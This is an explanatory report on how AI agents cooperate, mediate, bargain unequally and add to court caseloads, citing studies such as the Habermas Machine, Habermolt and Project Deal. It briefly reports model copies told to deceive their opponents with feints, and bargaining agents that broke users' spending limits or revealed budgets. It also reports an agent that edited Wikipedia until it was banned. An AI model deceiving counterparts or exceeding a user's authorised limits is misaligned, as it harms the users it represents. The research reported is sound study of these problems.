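Software could also make promises that people can't, because one program can read another before either acts. Two assistants might each have to choose whether to honour a deal. If both honour it, each user gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, its user gets 0 and the other user gets 5. Whatever the other assistant does, each assistant gets more for its own user by breaking the deal. Two assistants that care only about their own users will therefore both break it, and each user will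 get 1 point.

Now suppose each assistant submits a short program to make the choice, and each program can read the other. One possible program honours the deal if the other program is identical to it, word for word, and breaks the deal otherwise. If both assistants submit this program, each user gets 3. If one assistant submits anything else, the other's program breaks the deal, so that assistant's user gets at most 1. Neither side gains by changing only its own program, a situation game theorists call a program equilibrium.

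Requiring identical code is too strict a test, since two companies are unlikely to write the same program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes an alternative called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. Logicians have shown that two FairBots can each find this proof, so they cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

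*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines programs that run each other instead of searching for proofs. With a small probability, say 5 percent, such a program cooperates outright. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its response. When two of them meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each one before it copies that. A program that always breaks the deal gets 5 in one case out of 20 and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, which is less than it would get by cooperating. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average and the calculation may never finish.

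Checkable promises don't determine which agreement people reach. In theory, programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves alone, including very lopsided ones. Rita's assistant could submit a program that only ever books Japanese food, which would work much like her non-refundable deposit. Two programs that always break deals are also in equilibrium.

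Language models might make the idea more practical, because they can judge what a program will do without proving it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on 239 programs that people had written for a repeated version of this game. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 percent after they scrambled every name in the code.

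Newer models would probably do better. But these programs weren't designed to mislead a language model, and someone trying to cheat would look for code that models misread. The researchers also had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs against each other over ten rounds. Each copy could read its opponent's previous program. Copies told to deceive tried feints but did not do much better than their opponents. This is mildly encouraging, though a stronger model might deceive a weaker one more easily.

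An assistant is much harder to read than a short program because it runs on a large neural network, and it may be impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. An assistant could instead write a short program for a single deal, but someone both sides trust would have to run it, to ensure that the code the other side read is the code that runs. The code might also reveal the user's limit. If a seller's program accepts any offer above $400, a buyer who reads it can offer $401.

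### An AI mediator

People also fail to cooperate because they don't notice how much they agree on. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator and tested it with 5,734 participants. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion.

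Groups of up to five people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second used each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the system held a simulated election based on these predictions. Participants ranked the leading drafts, criticised the winner and then ranked revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

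Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Many also changed their views, leaving the groups less divided. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. The preference was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts it at just over 56 percent, where 50 percent would mean no preference. Speed may be the larger advantage, since the AI took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

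Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election affected how strongly people endorsed the statements more than any other part of the system did. This matters for fairness because designers can inspect and change a voting rule more easily than a model's writing. The system at first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but gave minorities too much weight after processing the criticisms. It could also misjudge people who don't write in standard English, since language models may predict their preferences less accurately.

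The same paper warns that statements meant to please very large groups could become bland. For 1,000 residents, the researchers suggest 100 virtual tables of ten people. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everyone. Residents could check the statement at every level. The experiments with groups of five do not show that this proposal would work. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which built the machine, so independent tests would be especially useful.

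Critics object to the aim of consensus as well as the method. The scholar Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. Participants in the 2024 study never spoke to one another, which may have made them more candid but gave them no chance to build trust. Trust probably matters more to two neighbours who have to live with their agreement for years than to five strangers who need an agreed text on the voting age.

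### Agreements among agents whose users are absent

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reduced people's direct participation much further. On its public website, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and joins debates by itself at intervals the user sets. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks possible joint statements and can propose its own. By May 2026 the site had 2,404 opinions from 159 agents in 140 debates.

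Agents that did not consult their users wrote similar opinions. The average similarity between opinions in the same debate was 0.745, where 1 is the closest possible match. It fell to 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, and agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive ones. This fits the earlier finding that copies of a model tend to give the same answer. A debate among a million agents could therefore look like broad public agreement even if the agents were mostly repeating the views of a few models.

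Users could edit anything their agent wrote, and a weekly email showed them the contribution that seemed most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's notes did not change its earlier contributions to other debates, so a more active agent left more mistakes behind.

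The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, using two AI models as judges rather than asking the users. The site's own method represented the agents best, but its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Asking one model to write something specific raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade agreement against substance, but their judges differed on the size of that trade-off. GPT-5.4 mini rated the specific statement as representing the agents better than a baseline statement in 26 percent of comparisons, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87 percent.

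The hardest objection is that deliberation is supposed to change people's minds as well as count their opinions. Participants in the 2024 study moved closer together after reading and criticising a statement, but a Habermolt user may never read the result. If a town council adopted a plan that residents' agents had endorsed, the residents might reasonably feel that nobody had asked them. The agents could instead find possible compromises, and residents could then discuss and vote on the final version themselves. This would save less time, but people would have a reason to stand by the outcome.

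### What agents would need in order to cooperate

Agents can't bargain, vote or keep promises for people unless others know whom they work for and can do something when a deal fails. In July 2026 Pattison and colleagues argued that meeting these conditions requires shared laws and norms as well as technical standards, and that much of the technology already exists.

| Need | What exists | What is missing |
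|---|---|---|
| Showing that a user has authorised an agent | Login standards such as OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, and digital credentials | A version for agents that most websites accept |
| Showing that many agents don't belong to one person | Accounts on closed platforms, and biometric checks | Widespread adoption |
| Using a website through an agent | Each site's own terms, and a few court rulings | A general law. US Senator Mark Warner released a draft, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026 |
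| Enforcing a deal | Contract law, courts and escrow | A cheap way to settle very small disputes |
| Deciding who pays for an agent's mistake | Long-established law on human agents | Clear rules for AI agents |

Pattison and colleagues suggest that where a person could visit a site anonymously, an agent should only have to show that somebody authorised it, without naming its user. That would be enough to read a news page but not to vote, because one person could send a thousand authorised agents. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes two likely responses to this problem. One is closed platforms that make users log in, but these would remain vulnerable to people who use agents to multiply their influence. The other is proof of personhood, which uses biometrics or other methods to show that each account belongs to a different person, but it would work only if most people adopted it.

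Human agents have legal duties of loyalty, care and obedience, which they breach if they exceed their instructions. An AI agent has no money and can't be sued, so courts would have to hold the user or the developer responsible. If users were always liable, they would be reluctant to delegate anything important, and if developers were always liable, they might block useful but risky tasks. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat it as an open question which institutions such an economy needs.

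Courts are too expensive for enforcing small deals. No resident will sue a truck company over an unpaid 20-cent clean-air charge, for example. Krier suggests using automated escrow and reputation systems, with courts as a last resort. But a bad reputation only deters an agent that can't switch to a new identity.

Existing norms are sometimes enough to deal with AI agents. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers soon noticed, the agent identified itself as AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers, and an agent that pretended to be human might have gone unnoticed for longer.

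## Who gains and who loses when access to assistants is unequal?

An agent that can prove whom it works for and make binding deals doesn't help people who lack one, and it may be of little help to people whose agent is worse than the other party's. Gabriel and colleagues described several forms of unequal access in 2024. Researchers have since begun to measure what happens when agents of different quality bargain with each other.

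### No assistant, a worse one or a harmful one

Some people have no assistant. OpenAI's dots, for example, come only with paid plans, which most ChatGPT users don't have. How much this matters depends on the task. Few people are harmed by not having a program that spots calendar clashes, but Gabriel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps some students write better university applications, which lowers other applicants' chances because places are limited. People without access sometimes gain too, for instance when researchers use an assistant to find a new drug, although the drug may be distributed unevenly, as Covid-19 vaccines were.

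Others have an assistant that works less well for them. A dot can pay for purchases only for some subscribers in the United States. Elsewhere, it can find a product but the user has to buy it. In a 2021 study of speakers of African American Vernacular English, Mengesha and colleagues found that people changed how they spoke when voice assistants failed to understand them, and that some felt alienated. When changing their accent works, the fault is hidden from the developer because its records show a successful request.

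An assistant can also be so bad that its user would be better off without it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a simulation in which AI agents bargained over products. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that people can run on their own computers, broke its user's spending limit in 11.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-4o mini. Every breach, by any model, affected a user who couldn't afford the full retail price. Harm can also fall on people who aren't users. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a police assistant that confuses Black people's faces, which could put the wrong person in a cell for the night.

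People can't always tell that a poor assistant is the problem. A jobseeker who gets no interview doesn't know whether another candidate was better or the assistant wrote a bad application. Such errors might even out over a lifetime if they were random, but they won't for someone whose assistant makes them because of the person's dialect or disability.

Unequal access to assistants matters more when people can reach a service only through one. Older technology has already created similar requirements. In 2023, migrants at the United States border who did not use a government phone app faced stricter requirements for asylum, and many utility companies make customers go through an automated agent before they can speak to a person. If a hospital took appointments only from assistants, it would shut out patients who had no assistant and patients whose assistants misunderstood them.

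### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to AI agents and from differences in their quality and number. Iason Gabriel, who led the DeepMind report, is one of the paper's four authors.

An agent may be formally available in a country where many people can't use it in practice, because they can't afford it or it doesn't support their language. Some people choose not to use agents, which Sharp and colleagues don't count as a barrier.

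An assistant's quality includes its knowledge and reasoning, speed, reliability, ability to operate other software, and disposition, such as how hard it pushes in a negotiation. Cheaper computing may give everyone an assistant that reasons well, but banks and websites would still decide which assistants can connect to them. A person could have excellent advice about switching bank accounts but no assistant that can make the switch.

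The number of agents matters because several can try different approaches at once. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved performance, especially on harder tasks. But copies of one model tend to produce overlapping answers, so the benefit of each extra copy can shrink quickly. Several weaker agents running on different models may do better than one stronger agent.

Sharp and colleagues argue that AI agents differ from earlier technology because they act as delegates. A word processor helps a tenant write to a landlord, but the tenant still has to write. An AI agent could contact forty landlords overnight and bargain with their agents. The outcome would depend partly on whose agent was better.

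Rich people have always been able to hire delegates, such as lawyers and brokers, and AI assistants differ mainly in cost. No company sends its best lawyer to argue with a customer over a $30 charge, but it could use its best AI agent in every such argument. How much an agent helps also depends on how good the other side's agent is. A tenant's agent could improve every year and still win her less if the landlord's agent improved faster. This concern is strongest when the two sides are dividing a fixed sum, and weaker when a good agent can find a deal that suits both.

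### When a stronger agent meets a weaker one

Zhu and colleagues tested the fixed-sum case. They had nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, act as buyers and sellers of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents received the retail price. The seller's agent also received the wholesale cost, as estimated by GPT-4o, and the buyer's agent received a budget. The agents could bargain for up to 30 rounds.

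To measure how much users lose by having a weaker agent, the researchers first had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, play both buyer and seller. The buyer got an average discount of 6.1 percent from the retail price. The researchers then replaced one side with a weaker model.

| Weaker model | Buyer's discount when the weaker model buys | Buyer's discount when the weaker model sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | 17.4% |
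| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 11.3% |

Buyers with weaker agents paid up to about 2 percent more than in the evenly matched case. Sellers with weaker agents took in 9.5 percent less on average, and 14 percent less in the worst case. Their profits would fall by a larger percentage. A dealer who buys a car for $18,000 and normally sells it for $20,000 would make $100 instead of $2,000 if the price fell by 9.5 percent.

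Sellers probably lost more because a seller's agent that bargains badly can give away the whole margin, while a buyer's agent that bargains badly usually ends up paying the retail price, which is only 6 percent worse than the evenly matched result. A large budget did not always help buyers. Agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and some revealed their budget and then paid more than the retail price.

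No people took part in the negotiations, so nobody could notice a bad deal. The dollar figures come from only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average price in those was about $1.4 million, so the figures mostly reflect expensive property. GPT-3.5 was already old at the time, so the gap between a free and a paid assistant today could be smaller.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 to spend and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on the company's messaging system without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

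People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The median price was $12. One employee's agent sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku.

Participants didn't seem to notice, rating deals made by either model as equally fair, at almost exactly the middle of a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Anthropic warns that people with worse agents may not realise they are losing out.

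That warning is plausible, since someone who pays $15 for a lamp can't tell that a better agent would have paid $12.50. But the participants saw the results of all four markets, though not which model had produced them. They may have cared more about getting a lamp they liked than about $2.50, and the same percentage loss on a car would be harder to overlook. Nobody bore the losses, because the employees exchanged goods only according to one of the all-Opus markets. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has an interest in the finding that its better one gets better deals.

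In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra studied the people who instruct AI agents. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would negotiate the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over the $4,000 difference. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned more if their agents did well. Someone whose agents won half of the $4,000 in each role received a $2 bonus.

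In one study of negotiation, results varied at least as much when people delegated to AI agents as when they negotiated for themselves. Participants' characteristics accounted for about 17 percent of the variation, although the agents had no information about those characteristics. Gender and personality traits predicted who did well, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. Using a better model made little difference. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest that it may become a new source of inequality.

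Anthropic found almost the reverse. The model mattered, and telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. This may be because Anthropic turned everyone's interview answers into instructions, while the participants in the car experiment wrote their own. An assistant that asks good questions might therefore reduce the advantage of people who write good instructions, but not the advantage of people who can pay for a better model. Anthropic's test of instructions was also narrow. MIT Sloan reports that in an international contest between negotiating agents in February 2025, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones. People can learn this for free, so some of the skill of instructing agents could spread quickly.

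Agents can also help people who don't use them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared AI systems that advised, coached or negotiated for people in bargaining among several parties. In groups that had access to the AI negotiator, people who did not use it also gained, because they received better offers. This makes sense if the agents found better trades. A landlord may care most about a long lease and a tenant about moving in early, and an agent that notices this helps both. Zhu and colleagues' agents bargained only over price, so such gains were not possible. Users in the *Choose Your Agent* experiment did not reliably adopt the AI negotiator even when they had access to it.

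Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate with suppliers at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026), but there is still no evidence that consumers' assistants routinely bargain. The first unequal negotiations may therefore be between large buyers and small suppliers. If those suppliers use weak agents, they will be in the position that was most costly in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues.

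### Who has which assistant?

Most of the data needed to measure how unequal access is today don't exist. In August 2026, Sharp and colleagues listed basic measures that researchers still needed to develop, such as how many people in each income group and region use agents, and how much worse free agents perform than paid ones on the same tasks.

More is known about chatbots than about agents. Sharp and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues that found rapid growth in ChatGPT use in low- and middle-income countries, which they attribute to an interface that requires only ordinary language. Rapid growth doesn't necessarily close the gap with richer countries. For example, if use rose from 2 to 8 percent of adults in a poor country and from 30 to 45 percent in a rich one, it would quadruple in the poor country, but the gap would widen from 28 to 37 percentage points.

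Education probably matters more for using agents than for using chatbots, at least for now. Giving an agent a goal with several steps and checking its work takes more skill than asking a question. Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to matter less as interfaces improve. Knowledge of the subject may still matter, because a person who understands pensions is more likely to notice that an agent has chosen a bad one.

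Language affects quality as well as access. Gabriel and colleagues cited reports from 2023 that some AI systems worked well only in English and made more serious errors in other languages. Newer models have probably improved, but someone who relies on an assistant in their only language may have no easy way to check its answers against a better source.

People who can pay more can get better agents and have them do more work. More capable models usually cost more for each piece of text they process, and harder tasks require more text, so difficult jobs cost more for both reasons. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have basic agents, while inequality persists in the most valuable uses. Zhu and colleagues found that larger versions within one family of models generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

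Governments could add to these differences. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and Sharp and colleagues suggest that states might one day allow companies to export only agents with weaker planning abilities or less autonomy. Such limits are speculative, but they would affect all users in a country, including those who could afford better agents.

People with the fewest alternatives may also depend most on their agents. If a service fails for a day, a wealthy user can call an accountant, while someone who used the agent because she couldn't afford an accountant may miss a tax deadline.

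### How assistants could narrow the gap

So far, less experienced workers have often gained the most from AI. Sharp and colleagues cite several studies, including field experiments with software developers, in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced workers. A tool can pass on methods that experienced colleagues already know, so novices have more to gain.

These studies mostly concern AI that helps a person do a job. An agent that does the whole job might replace novices instead of helping them. Sharp and colleagues report that the overall labour market looked fairly stable, but that hiring for junior roles had fallen in industries exposed to AI, while senior employment there held steady or grew. AI also doesn't help every beginner. A field experiment with entrepreneurs in Kenya found uneven effects.

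Another reason for optimism is that, if models keep getting cheaper to run, free agents may soon do what only expensive ones can do today. For tasks with a fixed standard, such as filling in a form correctly, it would then hardly matter that someone else has a better agent. Public agencies could offer agents that fill in forms and look for benefits a person has not claimed. Paperwork burdens people with low incomes the most, so they could gain the most.

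Assistants could also give ordinary people help that only the wealthy can now buy. Pattison and colleagues mention lawyers, consultants, brokers and personal assistants. They add that agents could identify customers with the same complaint and coordinate their response, which few people have time to do. Negotiation is one example of how good this help might become. On *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on cases from a business-school course, GPT-5 matched or beat students who had taken a semester of negotiation classes and been coached just beforehand.

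Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a $600 deposit from each of two tenants. One hires a lawyer and recovers all of it, while the other can't afford a lawyer and recovers nothing. If the first instead used an expensive AI agent and recovered $600, and the second used a free one and recovered $350, the gap between them would shrink from $600 to $250, even though their agents were unequal. Pattison and colleagues accept that weaker agents lose to stronger ones, but they ask whether this is worse than the inequality that already exists.

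The answer depends partly on what the landlord does. If he also gets an agent, and it finds a plausible reason to deduct something from every deposit, the tenant with the free agent may recover less than $350, and tenants who never had a dispute may now have one. To settle this, researchers would need to compare people who have weak agents with people who have none, in a market where companies also use agents. Studies that compare strong agents with weak ones don't answer the question.

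### Free agents, even matches and fixed prices

The most direct remedy is to give everyone a good enough agent. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to one. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society must fairly distribute the things people need whatever their goals, such as income and basic liberties. On this view, people need an agent that works for them, though some may have better agents than others.

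The results from Zhu and colleagues suggest roughly how much a minimum standard could help. A seller who moved from GPT-3.5 to Qwen2.5-14B would give away an average discount of 11.3 percent instead of 17.4. An evenly matched seller gave away 6.1 percent, so the better agent would remove a little over half of the disadvantage. Some of that disadvantage would return if the buyer then upgraded too. A minimum standard for bargaining agents would therefore have to rise as companies' agents improve, while a standard for filling in forms could stay much the same.

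Governments could run such an agent themselves or pay for people to use private ones. A public agent would have no advertisers to please, but citizens might not trust it to help with an appeal against the government. Sharp and colleagues warn that a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Subsidies would let people choose, and would work better with a ban on hidden commissions. Otherwise, public money could pay for agents that steer poor users towards sponsors.

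Pattison and colleagues mention another proposal, in which agents carry credentials so that they deal only with agents of similar ability. This could work in a market like Anthropic's, where individuals trade with one another, though it would be simpler for the operator to give everyone the same model. It would help a bank's customers much less, because they can't choose the bank's agent and may have no other bank to go to. Users of weak agents might also be unable to reach the best offers if stronger agents had made them. A credential based only on the model wouldn't reflect the differences in instructions that Imas and colleagues found.

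Sometimes the better remedy is a fixed price. When a shop charges everyone the same, a customer with a weak agent pays no more than one with a strong agent. Negotiating through agents takes little effort, which makes it tempting to haggle over things that now have a price tag, including small purchases where a weak agent's losses would be hard to see. Regulators could require fixed prices for essentials such as electricity and leave people free to bargain over goods like snowboards. The drawback is that some people who now get a discount by asking would lose it.

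None of these remedies addresses how many agents each person has. When a clinic releases ten appointments at midnight, a patient with fifty agents checking the website has an advantage over a patient with one, however good that one is. Sharp and colleagues warn that general caps on the power of agents could hold back innovation. A clinic could instead accept one request per patient and draw lots, which would remove the advantage of the extra forty-nine agents without limiting how many a research laboratory can run. It would still have to check that each request came from a different patient, and take requests by telephone from people who have no agent.

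## How do assistants affect institutions and people who do not use them?

Employers, courts and magazines have to read what people send them, and they have long relied on the effort of writing to limit how many submissions arrive. That effort can also show who is serious. An assistant that writes an application in seconds removes both benefits. These institutions can't draw lots, as a clinic can for appointments, because they have to judge what they receive.

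In February 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of submissions, a surge attributed to language models, and temporarily closed to new ones (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*). The closure also kept out writers who had never used AI.

### Cover letters that stopped working

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that completing a task can signal ability if the task is easier for able people than for others. Suppose a good programmer can write a convincing proposal in ten minutes and a weak programmer would need two hours. An employer can then learn something about the programmer from the proposal without checking its content. Once an assistant can write the proposal for either programmer, the employer can learn little from any proposal, including one written without an assistant.

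In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off digital tasks. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, which includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Each application consisted of a price and a short proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job, and click records to measure how long most applicants had spent on it.

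Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised the applicant's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, on jobs worth $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63 on average.

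To estimate who gained and lost, the researchers modelled the market before ChatGPT and then simulated it without proposals. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often, the least able fifth were hired 14 percent more often, and wages fell by 5 percent. Employers were almost exactly as well off, because lower prices made up for less able workers. Skilled freelancers lost the most, whether or not they used AI.

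The simulation assumes that employers learn nothing from proposals, which may exaggerate the loss. It also describes a market where employers don't know the applicants, and where ratings and other visible facts explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Employers who interview applicants have other ways to judge them. Freelancer.com itself made proposals easier to produce in April 2023, when it gave paying members a tool that writes them. Employers can't see who used it.

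### Lawsuits without lawyers

American federal courts can't stop accepting cases. For two decades, about 11 percent of their civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8 percent in the year to September 2025, with 41,490 such cases, up from an earlier average of 23,210. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing the complaint. Complex areas such as patent law barely changed.

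Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI explains the rise in filings. It points out that filings began to grow in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt increased, and that federal agencies which used to sue on behalf of ordinary people cut back sharply in 2025.

The debt explanation fits the data poorly. People who fall behind on a credit card usually get sued, so more debt should have meant more defendants without lawyers, but their number fell slightly. The retreat of federal agencies better explains part of the increase in 2025, though the share had already reached 14.5 percent the year before. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Everyone got access to the new models at once, so the researchers could only compare the courts with the same courts in earlier years.

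They also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year, through a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that such detectors can wrongly flag people who write English as a second language and can miss paraphrased AI text. The single flag in the earlier years suggests that false alarms are rare on legal complaints, but any AI-written complaints the program missed would make the true share higher.

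These cases generate more paperwork than before, though they don't take longer to resolve. By the second quarter of 2025, filings, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of cases without a lawyer had risen 158 percent per court above the earlier average. Cases with lawyers also generated 23 percent more entries each. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge said that people who once filed one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes. Much of the extra work falls on judges and court staff, along with opponents who have to reply.

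### The people whom effort kept out

The effort of writing a complaint keeps out people with weak claims, but also people with good claims who lack time, education or confidence. If that effort mainly kept out weak claims, the new cases should do worse than the old ones. Shah and Levy found little sign of this among cases that ended within 180 days. Dismissals rose from about 60 to 63 percent and settlements from 20 to 23 percent, while outright losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Outright wins stayed below 1 percent. Because there were many more cases, settlements rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 a quarter.

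The effort helped employers on Freelancer.com find able workers, but in the courts it may mostly have limited the number of people who got in, excluding others whose claims were about as good. However, official outcome categories are crude, and a settlement may be worth very little.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, flagged complaints as AI-like if they had unusually even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI systems favour. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, the flagged ones contained more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per 1,000 words compared with 4.4. But courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. The assistant may have made weak cases look stronger, or people with weak cases may have relied on it more.

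Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI may widen access to drafting without widening access to justice. The flagged complaints came more often from people whose names had not appeared in the sample before (79 percent compared with 70), so a few habitual litigants don't explain them. But the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fee waived because they were poor fell from 42 to 36 percent, which suggests that the surge is not mainly among the poorest. Being heard has value even for people who lose, but a chatbot that encourages a hopeless claim can lead its user to pay the $405 filing fee and worry for months.

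Helping one person can also make another wait longer. In Vermont's federal court, cases filed without a lawyer rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. In most of the new cases, people asked the court to make the immigration service decide a delayed application, and online guides explained how to draft the request with Microsoft's Copilot. If the service decides those applications first without hiring more staff, applicants who didn't sue will wait longer.

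### Where the evidence is mostly testimony

Justice Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, asked ChatGPT for help as if he had lost his job. Within ten minutes he had an application ready to file. Dynamic Business reports that the Commission received just over 30,000 cases a year until about 2023 and 44,075 in 2024–25. The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims 'placing strain'* reports that it received almost as many in the first ten months of the following year.

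In iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, Hatcher says "the only reasonable inference" is that AI is the main cause of the growth in claims. He bases this on the timing, the wording of applications and his own experiment. The Commission also gained new powers in these years, which could also have increased claims, but according to *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*, an analysis by the law firm HFW, he says the growth came from older types of claim, such as unfair dismissal. His inference is plausible, but nobody has counted how many applicants used AI.

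The figures from other courts and tribunals leave even more room for other causes.

| Body | Measured change | What is known about AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Australia | Cases involving people without lawyers rose from 477 to 861 in a year | The court's figures don't link the rise to AI |
| British employment tribunals | Single claims rose 28 percent in a year, comparing April to June | Judges describe AI's contribution as anecdotal |
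| Berlin-Brandenburg State Social Court | 28 percent more cases than in 2025 | A judge blames AI partly, and also stricter benefit sanctions |

The Australian and British figures come from EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) and *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), and the German ones from UA.News' *Germany's social courts see surge in filings, some linked to AI* (2026). Headlines can overstate what the figures support. For example, Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* relies on a warning from judges, which can't show how much of the rise AI caused.

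Evidence on complaints to British councils and politicians is weaker still. In TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, a caseworker for a Member of Parliament estimates that half the emails her office receives are "some form of AI", and another account describes a complaint of about 200 pages. These accounts show how the work has changed for some staff, but not how many complaints AI has added.

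### Fees, forms and declarations

Institutions can replace the lost effort in several ways, each of which burdens different people. Hesse's justice minister suggested a 15-euro fee for urgent cases in Germany's social courts, where many people are contesting cuts to their benefits. A fee would reduce the number of cases again, but it would filter people by money instead of effort. The welfare association VdK proposed online forms with clear questions and a length limit, which would save judges reading time without charging anyone but wouldn't reduce the number of cases.

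Tribunals can also penalise individuals. The Fair Work Commission ordered a former Aldi employee to pay A$1,230 after he relied on AI-generated arguments for a claim he should have known would fail, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. In Minnesota, Judge Patrick Schiltz ordered court staff to shred any further filings from a man who had added 50 AI-assisted documents to a lawsuit that the court had dismissed once. Such penalties deter abuse without charging everyone else, but a judge has to read the case before imposing one.

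Screening complaints with AI would be faster, but the president of Potsdam's social court says judges can't simply feed long ones into the available tools, because the files often contain confidential medical data. Current guidance bars American federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that rule or sending simple cases to lower-ranking judges.

Pattison and colleagues describe how website owners came to treat automated traffic in general as hostile and adopted free tools that test whether a visitor is human. People who browse for themselves must also pass these tests. The small code-hosting sites that went offline were overloaded by data-gathering programs, so their crashes don't show how much extra work AI-written contributions create for the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

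### How to measure effects on a whole society

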